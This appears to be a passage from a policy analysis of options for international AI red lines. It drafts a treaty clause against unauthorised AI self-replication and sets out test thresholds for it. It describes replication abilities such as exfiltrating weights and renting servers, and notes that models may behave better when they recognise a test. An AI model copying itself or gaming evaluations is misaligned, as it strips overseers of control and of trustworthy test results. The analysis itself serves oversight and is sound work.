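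The bilateral option is also weakest on verification. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists mistrust over intent, access and relative advantage, but treats the two bureaucracies as a more immediate obstacle, since neither country has a mature system for governing the most advanced AI. Everyone else would also have to rely on an agreement they had no part in, and the two powers could drop it whenever relations soured.

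### Shared thresholds and common tests

In Seoul in 2024, ministers promised to set shared risk thresholds, but they let the promise lapse. A revived version would specify, for a few dangers, the capability level at which a developer must apply particular safeguards, and the test for whether a model has reached it. The organisers of the Global Call think it could build on the companies' frameworks, several of which already contain such thresholds, though each defines them differently.

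Regulators can measure either computation or capability. Computation is easy to count before a model exists. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's 2025 law applies from 10²⁶. But computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and developers get more capability from the same amount every year. A capability test measures the danger directly, but evaluators can run it only once a model exists, and the result depends on how hard they try to bring the capability out. The two measures work better together. Regulators can use computation to decide which developers must test their models, then use the results to decide what those developers may do next.

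*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* supports the choice of subject. It examines nine policy areas for harm that crosses borders, the risk that companies will move to countries with laxer rules, differences in government capacity, and the need for common standards. It finds strong benefits from international rules in areas including model evaluations and incident monitoring, but not in data privacy.

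The governments that run testing institutes would have to agree, and in practice so would the developers that give them access. Governments and companies have already laid much of the groundwork by promising a common evaluation framework in the Paris Call. They have not agreed what should follow from a bad result, which is also the main objection to using thresholds as red lines. A developer may cross a threshold if its safeguards are adequate, so the dispute becomes what counts as adequate, and a company that passes can present its product as approved.

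### Reporting incidents across borders

Governments could agree to tell each other when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm abroad. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, doubts that comprehensive rules will come soon and suggests that emergency mechanisms may be "the minimum common ground available". The US–Chinese channel connects only two governments, while the Finnish–Norwegian call asked for shared reporting among many. The Future Society, which co-runs the Global Call, helped hold an expert workshop on AI incidents in November 2025, according to its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026).

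A treaty on nuclear accidents offers a precedent. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments detected the fallout. Five months later states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect that October. It obliges a government to notify any country the radiation might reach. It does not ban any kind of reactor, and governments may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

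The speed fits what *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026) argues, that rapid progress on global rules may become feasible only in a crisis. Campaigners can have a text ready before a crisis, as the ozone negotiators did. The AI incidents of July 2026 were much milder than Chernobyl, and no draft was ready when they happened, which may partly explain why they led to general appeals.

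Incidents would be harder for other countries to detect under an AI convention on this model than under the nuclear one. Fallout drifts over foreign detectors, whereas an attack by an AI agent can look like any other hacking, and the only proof may be in the developer's own logs. States would therefore need domestic laws requiring companies to report incidents. Companies might then look less carefully for incidents they would have to report. A reporting agreement also prohibits nothing, so the campaign could not honestly present it as a red line.

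### Ways to commit governments to the next step

A General Assembly resolution needs only a majority, and in 2024 the Assembly adopted two on AI without a vote, one led by the United States and the other by China. Neither asked governments to give anything up. A resolution inviting negotiations on prohibitions would probably divide the Assembly, as the autonomous weapons resolutions did, and four years of those did not change the positions of the states that opposed them. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), a South African commentary, still favors the Assembly. It argues that most African countries use advanced models without producing them, yet may suffer more than their share of the resulting fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks, and that their governments would have little say in a smaller forum.

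Willing governments could instead issue a ministerial statement. Those behind the Finnish–Norwegian call, for example, could promise to open negotiations in a named place on a named date. Støre told Politico that the G7 and the G20 have a "somewhat more focused approach" than the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which reports his remarks in Romanian. Only the signatories would need to agree to the statement, but they control few of the leading developers.

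The most ambitious intermediate outcome would be a mandate, with a deadline, to negotiate a framework convention with later protocols. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) describes a treaty that leaves its obligations and mechanisms underspecified, and protocols that fill them in. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues) proposes such a treaty with protocols on specific issues. This structure suits a technology that changes quickly, because governments can amend a protocol without reopening the treaty.

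It also lets governments postpone everything difficult. The mandate would be more useful if it named the subject of the first protocol and required negotiators to finish both texts together, as the CCW's founders did in 1980.

| Option | Advocates | What it would contain | Who must agree | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow prohibition | The Standard, for a stronger version | One act that both powers forbid themselves | The United States and China | Others have no say; no verification |
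| Shared thresholds and tests | Red-lines organisers; *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Levels of capability, a common test, required safeguards | Governments with testing institutes, and developers | A threshold permits what it does not forbid |
| Incident reporting | Lee; Finland and Norway | A duty to warn affected countries | Any group of governments; companies through domestic law | Prohibits nothing |
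| General Assembly resolution | Red-lines organisers | An invitation to negotiate | A majority of those voting | Opponents can ignore it |
| Ministerial statement | Red-lines organisers | A named place and date for talks | The signatories | Few leading developers inside |
| Dated mandate for a framework convention | Villalobos and Maas; Cass-Beggs and colleagues | General duties, then protocols | The states in the chosen forum | The framework may stay empty |

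A campaign could seek a ministerial statement that includes both a prohibition and a date. The statement would repeat the autumn's appeals if it contained no prohibition, and a prohibition without a date could end up like the cloning declaration.

### Five questions to ask of a result

Campaigners will have to judge offers quickly, often in the last hours of a conference. Five questions, based on the weapons talks and earlier treaties, can help them.

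1. Does the result name a forbidden act? Drafters can turn a named act into a treaty clause, and critics can hold a government to it.
2. Can somebody outside the government or company detect a breach? If nobody can, a rival will assume cheating and keep its own options open.
3. Does it fix a next date and a body to do the work? The ozone negotiators had both when opinion shifted in their favour.
4. Does it leave a binding form open? A text that commits its signatories to voluntary measures for good gives opponents a reason to refuse anything further.
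5. Does it still work if one major power stays out? A result that depends on every power gives each of them a veto over all that follows.

The table applies the questions to four results.

| Question | Guiding principles, 2019 | CCW mandate, November 2026 | Finnish–Norwegian call | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act? | No | No | No; human control in general terms | Nearly: models must not hack in unintended ways |
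| Detectable breach? | No | Only a missed report | Partly: outsiders could notice a release without tests | Often, because victims notice hacking |
| Date and body? | Not in the principles, though the GGE went on meeting | Yes: the GGE, 2028 | No | Yes, but the body is each company's own board |
| Binding form open? | Yes | Yes, and the GGE must recommend one | Yes | Yes; the companies accept that laws may follow |
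| Works without one major power? | No; consensus | No; consensus | Yes; two are already absent | Without China, yes; without the United States, no |

The mandate is strongest on procedure but sets no rule of its own. Unlike the CCW texts, the call can add signatories without anyone's permission but gives them little to carry out because, as Hindustan Times noted, it specifies no thresholds and creates no testing regime.

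The accord does well on these questions even though it is voluntary and involves only one government. The questions don't cover who enforces a promise or how many countries it applies to, and a company can meet every date in the accord while its auditor tells the public nothing. Counting the favourable answers would therefore be misleading. The test is useful for finding what a result lacks, but a high score doesn't predict a treaty, because the governments that matter may still not want one.

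Of the six options, the ministerial statement can meet most of the conditions if its drafters include a prohibition and a common test. It can name an act, set a date and leave the legal form open, and it does not need the United States or China to take part. The nuclear promise between those two countries does not meet the condition on dates and collapses if either withdraws. Thresholds and reporting duties can help detect violations but need an accompanying political text. An Assembly resolution could also set a date and survive a refusal, but its sponsors would probably have to remove any precise ban to keep their majority.

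### One red line, from slogan to clause

"No AI system may copy itself without permission" is a good candidate for such a statement. The Beijing scientists and the Global Call both include it, and *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* favours it because it involves identifiable actions.

Both existing versions are still too broad because they cover self-improvement as well as copying. Self-improvement is much harder to separate from ordinary work, since developers already use AI to write code for their next models. A first clause should therefore cover only copying.

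Both versions also depend on what a system is able to do. RepliBench, a set of tests that Britain's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, divides replication into four abilities: getting money and computing power, copying out the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing them on a new machine, and keeping the copy running. The best models of that time could already rent servers, and could copy weights where security was weak, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that lasted. Models have become far more capable since. A flat ban on the ability to replicate might outlaw systems already on sale, and governments would refuse to sign it or sign and ignore it. It makes more sense to ban the act of replication and require safeguards for systems capable of it.

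The act needs a definition that separates clear cases from doubtful ones. The supporters' method in the OECD post is to mark what is plainly acceptable and what is plainly not, then narrow the grey area by working through cases. Some of these are easy to foresee:

- A cloud service starts more copies of a chatbot when more customers arrive. The operator has approved this in advance, within limits, so it is acceptable.
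- An agent starts twenty helpers to finish a task. This is acceptable if the operator allowed twenty, and a breach if the operator allowed five.
- A user tells an openly published model to spread itself across other people's computers. The user has approved, but the owners of the computers have not, so the definition must require their approval too.
- A thief steals a model's weights and runs them. No AI system did the copying, so this belongs under rules on security.

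The threshold depends on a test, and no test can prove that a system will never try to copy itself. If a system makes no attempt in *n* independent runs, its true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. So 300 such runs put the rate below 1 per cent, and 3,000 put it below 0.1 per cent. If people used the system a million times a day under similar conditions, a rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean a thousand attempts a day. Ordinary use gives a system less reason to copy itself than a test built to provoke copying, but users who try to defeat the safeguards raise the risk. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Passing is therefore a minimum condition, and the clause also has to require controls and reporting after release.

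With these points settled, a draft might read as follows. The numbers and dates are illustrative.

1. Unauthorised replication occurs when an AI system causes a working copy of itself, or a modified version with similar abilities, to run on a computer without prior approval from the system's operator and the computer's owner. Approval may be general if it limits the number of copies, their location and their duration.
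2. Each participating government shall forbid developers and operators under its jurisdiction, and suppliers to its market, to cause unauthorised replication. They shall stop running or supplying any system that has replicated without authorisation until independent evaluators confirm that they have corrected the cause.
3. Before using a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations outside a sealed environment, including for its own work, a developer shall have evaluators test it. In 300 runs they shall instruct the model to replicate. If it succeeds once, the developer may use it only with agreed controls on its weights, its access to computing power and its network connections, and may not publish the weights. In 3,000 further runs they shall give it ordinary tasks. If it attempts replication once, the developer may not use it until it passes a new test.
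4. A government that learns of unauthorised replication shall inform the other participants within 72 hours.
5. The participants' AI safety institutes shall publish the test by 30 June 2027 and try it on volunteered models by 31 December 2027. Ministers shall meet by 30 June 2028 to decide whether to adopt the clause as a binding protocol.

Each part will draw objections. Developers of open models will oppose the ban on publishing weights because it could end open release of the most advanced models. A threshold of one success in 300 runs may be too strict if the success is a harmless fluke, and too lax for a system that millions will use. The 10²⁶ threshold will cover fewer dangerous models as training becomes more efficient, so the institutes would need the power to lower it. Following Finke's point about exit, the ministers could also say in advance what evidence would let them relax the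 controls, while keeping the ban on the act itself.

The clause would still not cover internal use by laboratories outside the participating countries. The second paragraph would apply to such a laboratory only if it wanted to sell its systems to participants, and even then the participants would learn of a breach mainly from victims, cloud companies or employees.

### How the three camps would answer

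Campaigners who hold out for a treaty would like the named act but dislike the last sentence, which leaves the legal form to a later meeting, as the CCW mandate does. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that count halfway through the November conference, which still ended without a protocol or a duty to negotiate one. The comparison with the CCW is only partly fair, because no outside government could veto the ministers' decision. The drafters could instead have the clause open for signature as a treaty on 30 June 2028 unless the ministers vote to change it. These campaigners would have good reason to insist on that, because governments that wanted to escape would have to do so in public.

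The gradualists would welcome the test. Engineers from different countries would have to agree on what counts as a copy and what counts as an approval. That kind of work gave the weapons talks their one clear gain, a common description. Singapore's delegate doubted the value of a weapons treaty without the main military powers, yet Singapore signed the Finnish–Norwegian call on its first day, although the United States and China were absent. Gradualists would still press for American and Chinese evaluators to take part in the 2027 trials, and would probably accept a delay in exchange. The campaign should be wary of accepting a delay with no end date.

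The American government would object more to the body than to the ban. Mail & Guardian notes that a June 2026 executive order rejected "overly burdensome regulation", and Washington might treat a condition on sales as a trade barrier aimed at its companies. But six of those companies have already promised that their models will not hack, and a system that installs itself on a stranger's server has usually hacked it. American evaluators could use the same published test without joining an international body. The same commentary notes that China has strategic reasons to resist rules shaped elsewhere. But Chinese scientists helped to write the Beijing red line on replication. Chinese institutes are more likely to use the test if they help to design it, and they would have to be invited before June 2027.
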